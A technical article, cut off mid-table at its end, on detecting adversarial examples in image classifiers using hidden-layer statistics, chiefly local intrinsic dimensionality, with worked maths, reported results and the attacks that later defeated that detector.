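# Detecting Adversarial Examples from Hidden-Layer Statistics: Local Intrinsic Dimensionality, Mahalanobis Distance and Deep Nearest Neighbors

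## Adversarial examples, hidden layers and how a detector is scored

An adversarial example is an input that someone has slightly altered to make a machine-learning model misclassify it. The standard illustration, reproduced in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019), is a photograph of a panda. The image classifier GoogLeNet labels the photograph correctly, but after an attacker adds a faint pattern that people do not notice, it labels the photograph a gibbon with high confidence.

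One defense against adversarial examples is to make the classifier label them correctly. Adversarial training, the main method of this kind, generates adversarial examples during training and teaches the network their correct labels. Another defense is to leave the classifier unchanged and reject suspicious inputs. Three detectors from 2018 do this using the network's hidden layers. The first estimates the local dimension of the data around an input, the second measures the input's distance from the average of each class, and the third checks whether the nearest training images have the label that the network predicts.

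Almost all the evidence about these detectors comes from image classifiers, and studies reuse the same few image datasets. MNIST holds 70,000 small grayscale images of handwritten digits. CIFAR-10 holds 60,000 color images, 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes such as trucks and airplanes. ImageNet is much harder to classify, with larger photographs in 1,000 classes.

### How small is a small change?

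Let $x$ be the original image and $x'$ the altered one, with every pixel value between 0 and 1. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) call $x'$ an adversarial example if the distance between $x$ and $x'$ is small and the network labels $x'$ incorrectly. In a targeted attack, the attacker also chooses which wrong label the network assigns.

Papers on adversarial examples mostly use two distances to measure how much an attack changes an image. The $L_\infty$ distance is the largest change to any single value. The $L_2$ distance, or Euclidean distance, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Papers on CIFAR-10 often allow an $L_\infty$ change of 8/255, about 0.031, so every value may change by up to eight of the 255 brightness steps in a normal image file. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values (three colors per pixel), so an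 attacker who changes every value by the full 8/255 reaches an $L_2$ distance of about 1.74. Attacks can succeed with much smaller changes. In one CIFAR-10 experiment in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017), attacks on an undefended network needed an average $L_2$ distance of 0.169, which is less than one brightness step per value when spread evenly over the picture.

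Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used a dot product to explain why such small changes matter. Suppose a unit in the network multiplies $n$ inputs by weights of average size $m$ and sums the results. An attacker who moves every input by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign raises the sum by $\epsilon m n$. No input changes by more than $\epsilon$, however large the image is, but the effect on the sum grows with $n$. For a CIFAR-10 image and $\epsilon = 8/255$, the sum rises by about 96 times the average weight size.

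### From pixels to representations

A neural network classifies an input by passing it through a series of layers. Each hidden layer multiplies the previous layer's output vector by a matrix, adds a constant vector and applies a simple nonlinear function, usually one that sets negative numbers to zero. The resulting vector of activations is that layer's representation of the input. The last hidden layer is called the penultimate layer because it is followed by a linear classifier, which turns its output into one score per class (a logit). The network predicts the class with the highest logit.

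A network turns a single image into a sequence of vectors. Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, count 26 in a 12-layer CIFAR-10 network, including the input and the final probabilities. Early vectors stay close to the pixels, while later ones relate more to what the picture shows.

The attacker controls only the pixels. But backpropagation, which is used to train networks, also gives the derivative of any smooth function of any layer with respect to each pixel. An attacker with a copy of the network can use these derivatives to steer its hidden representations as well as its final label.

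### The standard attacks

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow and colleagues, takes one step. It computes how the network's loss $L$ (its training error on the correct label $y$) changes with each pixel, and moves every pixel by $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss:

$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x, y)).$$

The basic iterative method (BIM) takes many smaller steps of the same kind and clips the result to stay within the budget. Ma and colleagues use two versions. BIM-a stops as soon as the label flips, while BIM-b runs for a fixed number of steps (50 in their tests) and can end up far beyond the decision boundary. Projected gradient descent (PGD) is nearly the same as BIM but normally starts from a random point within the budget. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) restarted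 PGD from 100,000 random points around individual images and found that the final losses were very similar. They conjectured that no attack using gradients alone would do much better.

PGD's extra steps make it a stronger attack than FGSM. Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025), in *A Few Large Shifts*, attacked an undefended CIFAR-10 network with a budget of 8/255. The network's accuracy was 92.49% on clean data, meaning inputs that no attacker has changed. FGSM cut it to 25.75%, and PGD cut it to zero.

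DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack have no fixed budget and look for the smallest change that works. DeepFool treats the network as if it were linear, computes the shortest step across the nearest class boundary, takes it, and repeats until the label changes. The attack that Carlini and Wagner (2016) introduced in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (papers also call it "CW" or "Opt") uses gradient descent to minimize

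$$\|x' - x\|_2^2 + c \cdot \max\big(\max_{i \neq t} Z_i(x') - Z_t(x'),\; -\kappa\big),$$

where $Z_i$ is the logit of class $i$, $t$ is the class that the attacker wants, and $c$ balances the two terms. The number $\kappa$ is the confidence setting. At $\kappa = 0$ the second term stops rewarding progress as soon as class $t$ draws level with its nearest rival. At higher values the attack keeps going until class $t$ leads by $\kappa$, and the outcome is a high-confidence adversarial example. The default is zero, which, as *Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last Hidden Layer Activations for Adversarial Robustness* (2022) notes, generally leaves the image close to the decision boundary. A detector that has only met default Carlini-Wagner examples has thus met only images that barely cross the line.

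### What the detectors have in common

The detectors run an input through the network as usual and keep its representations from one or more layers. They score each representation by how much it differs from those of clean training data. Then they combine the layer scores into one number and reject the input if that number falls on the adversarial side of a threshold.

Detectors often combine the layers' scores with logistic regression, which learns a weight for each score from labeled examples. Ma and colleagues train theirs with adversarial images as one class and both clean and randomly noisy images as the other. The noise is about as large as the adversarial change. Without the noisy images, the regression might learn to flag any altered picture. A drawback of this design is that the weights depend on the attack used to create the training examples.

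Setting the threshold requires only clean data. Yun and colleagues take $n$ clean images that were not used to fit the detector, sort their scores from lowest to highest, and use the score at position $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$, rounded up, where $\alpha$ is the share of false alarms the defender will accept. With 999 images and $\alpha = 5\%$, the threshold is the 950th lowest score. Averaged over random draws of those images, the false alarm rate is then at most 5%, provided that future clean inputs come from the same source. If they don't, the rate can be much higher. A threshold meant to flag 5% of clean CIFAR-10 images flagged 78.78% of pixelated ones, even though none were adversarial.

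These detection methods assume that natural and adversarial images tend to lie in different regions. Almost none of the possible arrays of 3,072 numbers look like a photograph, and researchers often suppose that the ones that do lie near a surface of far lower dimension, called the data manifold. Surveying earlier work, Ma and colleagues describe adversarial examples as lying close to that surface but off it, in regions where natural data almost never fall. Wiyatno and colleagues report the same idea and compare adversarial examples with human optical illusions, which also exploit inputs unlike those that perception normally handles. Detectors use hidden layers because distances between raw pixels track meaning poorly. If a picture still looks like a cat but the network has moved its representation most of the way to "dog", that representation might lie where neither real cats nor real dogs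 do, and a fairly simple statistic could detect this. Kernel density scoring, the earlier method that Ma and colleagues compared their own measure with, relies on the same assumption.

The premise was already in some doubt by 2018. In 2017, Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors, defeated all of them, and concluded that no known intrinsic property separates adversarial images from ordinary ones. One of their cases shows how a real statistical difference can mislead. Adversarial MNIST digits differed clearly from clean ones along the directions in which clean digits vary least, but this was because the attack had slightly brightened the border of the picture, which is almost always pure black in MNIST. An attacker can avoid this by leaving the border unchanged, and the difference disappeared on CIFAR-10.

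The standard attacks minimize the change in pixels or maximize the classifier's error, and place no constraint on the hidden representation. Their output may look odd in the hidden layers only because the attacks weren't designed to prevent it. Detecting them therefore doesn't establish the stronger claim a defender needs for security, that no adversarial example within the perturbation budget looks clean.

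### Why a high AUROC can mislead

A detector can flag clean inputs or miss adversarial ones, and moving its threshold to reduce one error tends to increase the other. The false positive rate is the share of clean inputs it flags, and the detection rate (or true positive rate) is the share of adversarial inputs it flags. The ROC curve plots the detection rate against the false positive rate for every possible threshold, and AUROC, or AUC, is the area under it. *RAID* (2020), which proposes another detector, gives the usual interpretation of AUROC as the chance that a random adversarial image ranks as more suspicious than a random clean one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. Many papers report AUROC as a percentage.

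AUROC counts every false positive rate equally, including rates that nobody would tolerate. Rates below 1% make up only one hundredth of the ROC plot's width. A detector that catches no adversarial examples below a 1% false positive rate, and all of them above it, therefore has an AUROC of 0.99, even though it is useless to anyone who needs to keep false positives under 1%.

The effect is less extreme in real detectors, but still easy to find. Yun and colleagues report their detector's results against FGSM on CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255, at a range of thresholds. Joining those points into a curve gives an AUROC of about 0.97, which makes the problem sound nearly solved. The last column below assumes that one input in 1,000 is an attack.

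| False positive rate | FGSM images caught | Clean images accepted and correctly labeled | False alarms per real one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 57.67% | 91.77% | about 17 |
| 5% | 86.79% | 88.53% | about 58 |
| 10% | 95.42% | 84.60% | about 105 |

At a 1% false positive rate, the detector misses more than 40% of FGSM images. Loosening the threshold catches most of those, but the detector then rejects far more clean inputs, and nearly every alarm is false.

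For this reason Carlini and Wagner advise authors to report at least the detection rate at 1% false positives. *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (2021) notes that many papers use 5%, and treats 50% as an extreme upper bound because it would halve the model's accuracy. *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training* (2019) calls AUROC impractical for judging detectors of adversarial examples. That may be too harsh, since AUROC is still fair for rough comparisons between two detectors, though it is a poor guide to whether either is worth deploying.

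These figures also depend on the attack used to generate the adversarial examples. One detector in Carlini and Wagner's 2017 study used the network's inner layers as input and caught 99% of examples from simple attacks such as FGSM. Against the Carlini-Wagner attack, the best version they could train caught 81% and also flagged 28% of clean images.

### Attackers who know about the detector

The attacks described so far are oblivious, meaning that they target the classifier without taking any detector into account. An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the detector, to fool the classifier and the detector at once. The usual method is to add a term to the attack's objective that penalizes a suspicious score, then run gradient descent as before. In an intermediate case, the attacker knows the detection method but doesn't have the trained detector. The attacker can then train a copy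 and attack it, hoping that the resulting examples also fool the original.

Only the adaptive test gives much evidence about security. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) invoke Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, that a system should stay secure even when the attacker knows how it works. They call resistance to an attacker who doesn't know about the defense a bare minimum that gives no evidence of resistance to stronger attacks.

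A defence can perform much worse when the attack also targets its detector. At a 5% false positive rate, Yun and colleagues' system either caught or correctly classified 99.27% of ordinary PGD images. When they had PGD lower the detector's score as well, under the same perturbation budget of 8/255, that figure fell to between 20.72% and 23.39%, depending on how much weight the attack gave to evasion.

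A failed adaptive attack is only weak evidence that a defense works, however. Athalye and colleagues point out that a defender has to show that no attack can succeed, since a single success refutes the defense, and that a badly built attack makes any defense look strong. In 2017 Carlini and Wagner attacked a detector that switches off random units in the network and measures how much the prediction varies. The detector still caught 60% of the adversarial examples from their first adaptive attack. After they rewrote the loss function, the attack evaded the detector 98% of the time.

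## Local intrinsic dimensionality: the measure, the detector and its reported results

The detector that Ma and colleagues published in January 2018 scores an input using the local dimension of the clean data around its representation. They estimate this dimension from distances alone, so they don't need to know the shape of the surface on which the data lie.

### From the volume of a ball to local dimension

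Doubling the radius of a disc multiplies its area by four, and doubling the radius of a ball multiplies its volume by eight. In general the volume of an $m$-dimensional ball grows as $r^m$. Anyone who knows the volumes $V_1$ and $V_2$ at two radii can therefore work out the dimension:

$$m = \frac{\ln(V_2/V_1)}{\ln(r_2/r_1)}.$$

A set of data points has no volume, but we can count the points instead. If the number of points within distance $r$ of a location quadruples whenever $r$ doubles, the data around that location behave like a two-dimensional sheet, even if each point is a vector of 3,072 numbers.

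Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) carries this idea over to probability distributions. The definition comes from Michael Houle, one of Ma's coauthors. Let $F(r)$ be the probability that a random data point lies within distance $r$ of $x$. The LID of $x$ at distance $r$ is

$$\mathrm{LID}_F(r) = \lim_{\epsilon \to 0} \frac{\ln\big(F((1+\epsilon)r)/F(r)\big)}{\ln(1+\epsilon)} = \frac{r \cdot F'(r)}{F(r)}.$$

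If widening the radius $r$ around $x$ by 1% takes in about 5% more data, the LID at that radius is about 5. The LID of $x$ is the limit of this quantity as $r$ shrinks to zero.

When $F(r) = c\,r^m$, the derivative is $c\,m\,r^{m-1}$ and the formula gives exactly $m$. The constant $c$ cancels, so the density of the data does not affect the result. Data spread evenly over a smooth $m$-dimensional surface through $x$ therefore have an LID of $m$ at $x$. Real data are less regular, and their LID is usually not a whole number. Ma and colleagues treat it as roughly indicating the dimension of the surface that would best fit the data near $x$.

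### Estimating LID from a few neighbors

Nobody knows $F$ for natural images, so in practice one estimates LID from the distances $r_1 \le r_2 \le \dots \le r_k$ between $x$ and its $k$ nearest neighbors in a sample. Amsaleg, Chelly and colleagues (2015), in *Estimating Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, derived several ways to do this from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the tails of distributions. The nearest neighbors' distances are the extreme low end of all distances from $x$, and under mild conditions that end of the distribution approaches a power law. Within a small radius $w$, a neighbor's distance $r$ then has a density of about $m\,r^{m-1}/w^m$. The log-likelihood of the $k$ observed distances is

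$$k \ln m + (m-1)\sum_{i=1}^{k} \ln\frac{r_i}{w} + \text{constant}.$$

The best-fitting $m$ is the one at which the derivative of this expression is zero. With $r_k$ as the radius $w$, that gives the maximum-likelihood estimator, which statisticians also know as the Hill estimator:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{LID}}(x) = -\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \ln\frac{r_i}{r_k}\right)^{-1}.$$

Suppose $x$ has four neighbors, at distances 2, 4, 6 and 8. Dividing by the largest distance gives 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. The natural logarithms of these ratios are −1.386, −0.693, −0.288 and 0, which average −0.592, so the estimate is 1/0.592, or about 1.7. If the neighbors are instead at 6, 7, 7.5 and 8, the logarithms average −0.121 and the estimate rises to about 8.2.

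Both points have four neighbors within a distance of 8. Around the low-LID point, the number of neighbors grows steadily with the radius, while around the high-LID point it stays at zero until the radius reaches 6 and then rises quickly to four. High-dimensional balls produce the second pattern because nearly all of their volume lies close to the surface.

Multiplying every distance by ten leaves the LID estimate unchanged. Unlike a measure of density, LID depends on the ratios between the neighbors' distances, not their absolute size. Ma and colleagues illustrate this with a normal point and an adversarial point that each have 50 neighbors, at the same average distance (0.19) and with the same kernel density (0.92). The estimated LID is 1.53 for the normal point and 4.36 for the adversarial one.

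The estimates are noisy. Amsaleg and colleagues show that for large $k$ the standard error is about $\mathrm{LID}/\sqrt{k}$, which is 22% of the true value at $k = 20$. By their formula, an estimate of 10 from 20 neighbors has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 7 to 18. In their experiments the estimates stabilized at around 100 neighbors, but using more neighbors includes points farther from $x$, where the power law may no longer hold. The estimates are also biased low in high dimensions. For points from a 20-dimensional Gaussian, the average estimate was 12.5 with 1,000 points in the dataset and 15.5 with 10,000.

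The estimates can be quite inaccurate and still be useful for detection, as long as adversarial images score differently from clean ones.

### Why adversarial examples might have a higher LID

Ma and colleagues start from a clean image $x$ on a data surface $S$, where the LID of $x$ is the dimension of $S$. An attacker can usually change every pixel, and so can move the image in any of the thousands of directions in pixel space. Few of those directions run along $S$, so the altered image $x'$ very probably lands off $S$, though close to it, in an adversarial region of much higher dimension. Ma and colleagues conclude that the theoretical LID of $x'$ is far greater than that of $x$.

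Ma and colleagues make another argument about the estimate that a detector can compute from clean neighbors. Some neighbors of $x'$ should lie on $S$, because $x'$ is close to it. If nearly all of them did, $x'$ would probably not be adversarial, so the rest must come from other surfaces. Neighbors from several surfaces together span a space of higher dimension than any one surface does, which should raise the estimate.

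Decent evidence supports the starting point that images have far fewer intrinsic dimensions than pixels. MNIST images have 784 pixels, but Amsaleg and colleagues found that their average LID was about 6.3, using 1,000 neighbors per image. They also noticed that points with high LID in a large set of image descriptors were in some sense outliers, and suggested that retrieval systems might filter out items with unusually high values as noise.

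The rest of the argument is a heuristic, which Ma and colleagues present as motivation rather than proof. The theoretical claim doesn't quite fit the definition of LID. If clean data lie exactly on $S$ and $x'$ is some distance off it, no clean data lie within that distance of $x'$. $F(r)$ is therefore zero at small radii, and the formula is undefined there because it divides by $F(r)$. For $x'$ to have the dimension of the adversarial region, the data would have to fill that region, which clean data don't.

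The claim about neighbors assumes that the network labels a point much as a vote among its neighbors would. A network need not do this, and it may well give the wrong label to a point whose neighbors nearly all come from $S$.

Neighbors from several surfaces also do not necessarily raise the estimate. The estimator uses only distances, not which surface a neighbor belongs to or what space the neighbors span. If two flat sheets cross at a point, the number of neighbors within distance $r$ of that point grows as $r^2 + r^2 = 2r^2$, so the LID is still 2, although the sheets together span three dimensions or more.

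A gap between the point and the data does raise LID, even with only one surface. Put $x'$ at height $h$ above a flat $m$-dimensional sheet of evenly spread data. The data within distance $r$ of $x'$ form a disc of radius $\sqrt{r^2 - h^2}$, so $F(r)$ is proportional to $(r^2-h^2)^{m/2}$, and

$$\frac{r \cdot F'(r)}{F(r)} = m \cdot \frac{r^2}{r^2 - h^2}.$$

LID is a third higher than the sheet's own dimension when the height is half the radius, and more than five times that dimension when the height is 90% of the radius. The worked example shows the same pattern, since its neighbors, at distances 6, 7, 7.5 and 8, begin only after a gap.

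But random noise also pushes an image off the data surface. LID can separate attacks from noise only if the network carries adversarial changes through to its hidden layers while damping noise of the same size, and whether it does has to be tested by experiment.

### Building the detector

Ma and colleagues train the detector as follows:

1. Take a minibatch (a small random batch) of 100 clean images. Make an adversarial copy and a noisy copy of each.
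2. Run all 300 images through the network and keep the output of every layer.
3. At each layer, find each image's $k$ nearest neighbors among the 100 clean representations, by Euclidean distance, and compute the LID estimate.
4. Repeat for further minibatches. Then train the logistic regression on all three kinds of image, with one LID value per layer as its inputs.

To score a new input, the detector compares it with a minibatch of clean training images in the same way. On CIFAR-10 this produces 26 LID values per image.

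They chose $k$ by cross-validation, picking the value with the highest AUROC averaged over all the attacks. This value was 20 for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 30 for SVHN, a set of color photographs of house-number digits.

Searching the whole training set for neighbors at every layer is slow, so small minibatches save time. The estimator is valid for any random sample from the same distribution, but in a smaller sample the nearest neighbors are farther away. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that estimates from small samples are unstable, but argue that the regression more than compensates for this instability. When they tried minibatches of 1,000, the best AUROC rose.

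The batch size is also hard to reconcile with the argument about several surfaces. A random batch of 100 images from ten classes has about ten per class, so with $k = 20$, at least half of a typical clean image's neighbors must come from other classes. If each class has its own surface, clean images also have neighbors on several surfaces, so this mixture alone can't distinguish adversarial images from clean ones.

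The procedure is also odd in that the clean batch for an adversarial image includes the image the attack started from, in both training and testing. A detector in real use would not have that image to compare with, so the tests differ from deployment. This doesn't obviously favor the detector, because noisy images have their originals in the batch too.

For Carlini-Wagner images on CIFAR-10, Ma and colleagues computed a separate AUROC for each layer. LID began to separate adversarial images from clean and noisy ones only in the fully connected layers after the convolutions, and it separated them best at the last layer, which outputs the class probabilities. When they plotted 100 images of each kind at that layer, the adversarial images had clearly higher LID. The curves for clean and noisy images nearly coincided, so the network did damp the noise, as the method requires.

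### The 2018 results

The main tests used three modest convolutional networks, with accuracies of 99.29% on MNIST, 84.56% on CIFAR-10 and 92.18% on SVHN. Ma and colleagues discarded every test image that the network misclassified, then used 80% of the rest to train the detector and 20% to test it. They trained a separate detector for each attack and tested it on that same attack.

Ma and colleagues used five attacks: FGSM (which they call FGM), both versions of BIM, Carlini-Wagner, and JSMA, which repeatedly changes the two pixels with the most influence on the label. For comparison, they also trained detectors on two older measures. Kernel density (KD) is high where a representation has many training representations close by. Bayesian uncertainty (BU) is high when the network's predictions vary a lot over repeated runs, here 50, with random units switched off. The table gives AUROC in percent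 for Ma and colleagues' detector and for KD and BU combined.

| Dataset | Detector | FGSM | BIM-a | BIM-b | JSMA | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | KD + BU | 82.43 | 99.20 | 98.81 | 90.12 | 95.35 |
| MNIST | LID | 96.89 | 99.60 | 99.83 | 92.24 | 99.24 |
| CIFAR-10 | KD + BU | 70.40 | 81.33 | 98.90 | 88.91 | 93.77 |
| CIFAR-10 | LID | 82.38 | 82.51 | 99.78 | 95.87 | 98.94 |
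| SVHN | KD + BU | 86.86 | 83.63 | 99.52 | 93.19 | 90.66 |
| SVHN | LID | 97.61 | 87.55 | 99.72 | 95.07 | 97.60 |

LID did best in all 15 comparisons, but in six of them the gap was under two points, so Ma and colleagues overstate the results when they describe the margins as large throughout. The gains against FGSM and Carlini-Wagner were clear, and the Carlini-Wagner figures drew the most interest because that was the strongest attack known at the time. The International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading machine-learning conference, selected the paper for an oral presentation that year.

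The detector did worst on FGSM and BIM-a on CIFAR-10, scoring about 82% on both. At that level, it ranks a clean or noisy image as more suspicious than an adversarial one in more than one pair out of six. FGSM's difficulty is surprising because it is the crudest of the five attacks, and on CIFAR-10 it changed images by an average $L_2$ distance of 2.74, against 0.37 for Carlini-Wagner. The detector was therefore not simply responding to the size of the change to the pixels.

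The tests left out misclassified clean images, so the results don't measure how often the detector falsely flags them. These images made up about 15% of the CIFAR-10 test set and might well have unusual representations. The main results are also all AUROC figures, without detection rates at a fixed false positive rate.

In practice, defenders don't know which attack they will face, so Ma and colleagues also trained detectors on FGSM alone and tested them on the other attacks. They ran this experiment only on CIFAR-10.

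| Detector trained on FGSM | BIM-a | BIM-b | JSMA | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KD | 69.15 | 89.71 | 85.72 | 91.22 |
| BU | 81.67 | 2.65 | 86.79 | 91.27 |
| LID | 82.30 | 91.61 | 89.93 | 93.32 |

LID again did best on every attack, and Ma and colleagues took this as a sign that different attacks lead to regions with similar dimensional properties. But its AUROC was lower than when the detector was trained on the attack being tested, by 5.6 points for Carlini-Wagner and 8.2 points for BIM-b. These drops are large for this range of scores. For Carlini-Wagner, the share of pairs of adversarial and normal examples ranked in the wrong order rose from about 1% to nearly 7%.

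The 2.65% AUROC for Bayesian uncertainty means that the detector ranked almost every pair of clean and adversarial images the wrong way round. FGSM images make the network's predictions less stable than clean images do, so the detector learned to flag unstable predictions. BIM-b pushes images so far past the decision boundary that switching off units hardly affects the prediction, and the detector therefore rated these images safer than clean ones. The same statistic can rise under one attack and fall under another, even when the attacks differ mainly in how far they push the image.

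Ma and colleagues ran each attack at its default settings, without looking for the strongest version, and left attacks with different confidence levels to future work. They called the detector a proof of concept and wrote that their main goal was to characterize adversarial examples rather than to offer a pure defense. They also tried one adaptive attack of their own and reported that it almost always failed. The results are good evidence that LID separates clean images from the output of five standard attacks at default settings, but they do not show whether it detects high-confidence adversarial examples from the Carlini-Wagner attack.

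### Intrinsic dimension and the size of an attack

Ma and colleagues also cite a theoretical link between LID and adversarial examples, which concerns how small a change is enough to disturb a point's nearest neighbors. The detector relies on a different property, that the changed point has a higher LID than clean data.

Amsaleg, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *The Vulnerability of Learning to Adversarial Perturbation Increases with Intrinsic Dimensionality*, studied classifiers that give each input the label of its single nearest neighbor. They showed that the expected amount of noise needed to make a more distant neighbor the nearest one falls as LID rises. Amsaleg, Bailey and colleagues (2020), in *High Intrinsic Dimensionality Facilitates Adversarial Attack*, extended the analysis to neighbor rankings in general, including attacks that move a point farther away instead of closer.

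The reason is easiest to see in the notation of Furon (2020), in *An alternative proof of the vulnerability of retrieval in high intrinsic dimensionality neighborhood*. Take a query point and its neighbor of rank $k_x$. An attacker wants to move that neighbor toward the query until it has the better rank $k_t$. In a dataset of $n$ points, about $n F(r)$ of them lie within distance $r$ of the query. If $F(r)$ grows as $r^\ell$, where $\ell$ is the LID, then the distance to the neighbor of rank $k$ grows as $k^{1/\ell}$. The attacker must therefore cover about this fraction of the distance to the query:

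$$\delta = 1 - \left(\frac{k_t}{k_x}\right)^{1/\ell}.$$

To make the 100th neighbor the nearest, the attacker has to move it 90% of the way when LID is 2, but only 37% when LID is 10 and 9% when it is 50. In high dimensions the 100th neighbor is hardly farther away than the first, so a small move is enough to overtake the neighbors in between. For large $\ell$ the fraction is close to $\ln(k_x/k_t)/\ell$, so it depends much more on LID than on the ranks, which enter only through a logarithm.

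The result assumes that the distances from the query are independent draws from one continuous distribution that behaves like a power law near zero. The formula holds in the limit as the dataset grows and the ranks stay fixed. Furon also assumes that the attacker can move a representation straight toward the query, which someone who controls only an image's pixels may not be able to do. The theory measures the change in the representation, not in the pixels.

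Furon, a coauthor of the 2020 paper, also corrected its main theorem. He showed that a change slightly larger than $\delta$ succeeds only with some probability, not with certainty as the theorem stated, because the distances vary randomly around their typical values. In the limit of a large dataset, the required fraction is distributed as $1 - B^{1/\ell}$, where $B$ follows a beta distribution with parameters $k_t$ and $k_x - k_t$. A move of exactly $\delta$ makes the 100th neighbor the nearest only about 37% of the time, whatever the LID. At an LID of 10, a 95% chance of success requires a move of 53% of the way, whereas $\delta$ is 37% of the way.

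Furon tested the corrected version on six datasets, four of which hold a billion points each, and found that it fit closely, with a small shift for CIFAR and ImageNet that he attributed to their smaller size. For these two he used representations from a ResNet50 network, and their LID estimates were often above 30. At an LID of 30, the formula gives about 21% as the typical distance that the 1,000th neighbor must move to become the nearest.

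*Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability* (2024) attributes imperceptible attacks to the gap between the data's intrinsic dimension and the larger dimension of the space around it, so for a given number of pixels a lower intrinsic dimension is worse. The paper proves, for two-layer networks, that this gap makes a network more vulnerable to changes that lead off the data surface. This is compatible with the result of Amsaleg and colleagues, in which a higher intrinsic dimension is worse, because the two results describe different attacks. Amsaleg and colleagues consider moves from one data point toward another, while the dimension gap matters for moves away from all of the data. It is less clear how well either explanation applies to the large networks that people attack in practice. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues wrote in *The Role of Input Dimensionality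 in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples* (June 2026) that researchers had rarely tested the assumptions behind such high-dimensional explanations.

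## How the local intrinsic dimensionality detector failed

Ma and colleagues tried to break the detector themselves before publishing it. Ma and colleagues added a penalty for high LID to the Carlini-Wagner attack, so that it minimized

$$\|x' - x\|_2^2 + \alpha \cdot \big(\ell(x') + \ell(\mathrm{LID}(x'))\big).$$

As in the original attack, $\ell(x')$ rewards a wrong label. The new last term rewards a low LID at the logits. A binary search chose the constant $\alpha$ between 0.001 and 1,000,000. The attack started from 1,000 clean test images. Against a detector that used LID at the logits only, the attack failed on 100% of images for MNIST, 95.7% for CIFAR-10 and 97.2% for SVHN. Against the full detector, it failed every time on all three datasets.

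Ma and colleagues had a reason to read this as robustness. In 2017 Carlini and Wagner had added a term for the kernel density detector to their attack's objective, which made their adversarial examples much harder to detect. The same approach had no such effect against LID, so Ma and colleagues concluded that an attacker gains nothing by putting LID into the objective. In the slides for their conference talk, they went a little further and stated that adversarial examples with low LID are difficult to generate. This fits their theory, because if adversarial regions have a high dimension, an attack that lowers the LID has to leave the region, and the network then stops misclassifying the example.

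The 100% figures for the full detector are weaker evidence than they look, because the paper describes an attack that lowered LID only at the logits, while the full CIFAR-10 detector used 26 LID values.

### Why the attack got stuck

Athalye and colleagues took the same failure rates as evidence that the attack was flawed. The Carlini-Wagner attack can change an image without limit, so it should be able to fool any classifier. If it doesn't, the search is stuck in a local minimum, and a modest change to the loss function often fixes this.

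Solutions existed, because an attacker who may change every pixel by any amount can turn a picture of a cat into an ordinary photograph of a dog. The network would classify it as a dog, and the detector would accept it, as it does most clean images. This would not be a useful attack, but if a search can't find even this solution, we learn very little from its failure about whether subtler ones exist.

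Athalye and colleagues traced the problem to the neighbor search. The gradient of the LID estimate is computed with the $k$ nearest clean images held fixed, so it doesn't reflect the other images that become nearest neighbors as the attack moves $x'$. With 20 neighbors in a minibatch of 100, the gradient leaves out 80 of the images.

A small example shows how this misleads the attack. The earlier point had neighbors at distances 6, 7, 7.5 and 8, and an estimated LID of 8.2. One way to lower the estimate is to move away from the fourth neighbor. If its distance rose to 9 and the others stayed the same, the estimate would fall to 4.8. But suppose a fifth image lies at 8.1. It becomes the fourth neighbor once the old one is farther away than that, and the estimate only falls to 7.6. The attack has followed its gradient correctly but achieved only a fraction of the expected improvement. A much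 better position might lie among a different set of neighbors, such as images of the class the attacker wants, but the gradient contains no information about that position.

When Athalye and colleagues penalized high LID in gradient attacks, the resulting images either kept their correct label or still triggered the detector. Later attacks on deep k-nearest neighbors dealt with a similar difficulty by replacing the neighbor search with smooth substitutes.

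### High-confidence examples

Athalye and colleagues attacked the classifier alone, using a high confidence setting, and left LID out of the objective rather than trying to repair its gradient. They tested two detectors, one that Ma and colleagues had trained on Carlini-Wagner examples and one that they trained themselves on FGSM examples.

With no pixel value changed by more than 0.015, which is under four brightness steps and about half the usual budget, the attack cut the CIFAR-10 model's accuracy to 2%. LID passed 97% of these images as benign. It passed 98% of untouched test images, so it flagged attacks hardly more often than it flagged clean data. (The overview table in the same paper lists 5% accuracy at 0.031 instead, a discrepancy that makes no difference to the conclusion.)

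This result is worse for the detector than a successful adaptive attack would have been, because the attack was oblivious. Athalye and colleagues could presumably guess which confidence setting would work, but an attacker who had never heard of LID might have chosen the same one.

An obvious defense was to train the detector on high-confidence examples too. Lu, Chen and Yu (2018), in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, tried this on the networks that Ma and colleagues had released. They attacked 1,000 correctly classified images per dataset and trained a separate detector for each attack and confidence setting $\kappa$, so each detector was tested on the same kind of example it was trained on. Then they trained detectors on a mixture of all five settings. The table gives their results for the Carlini-Wagner attack on CIFAR-10.

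| Confidence $\kappa$ | AUROC, same $\kappa$ in training | Detected, same $\kappa$ in training | Detected, mixed training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.05 | 89.17% | 44.58% |
| 10 | 93.87 | 65.35% | 43.05% |
| 20 | 83.24 | 43.18% | 42.67% |
| 30 | 82.87 | 43.31% | 43.69% |
| 40 | 82.87 | 40.38% | 41.65% |

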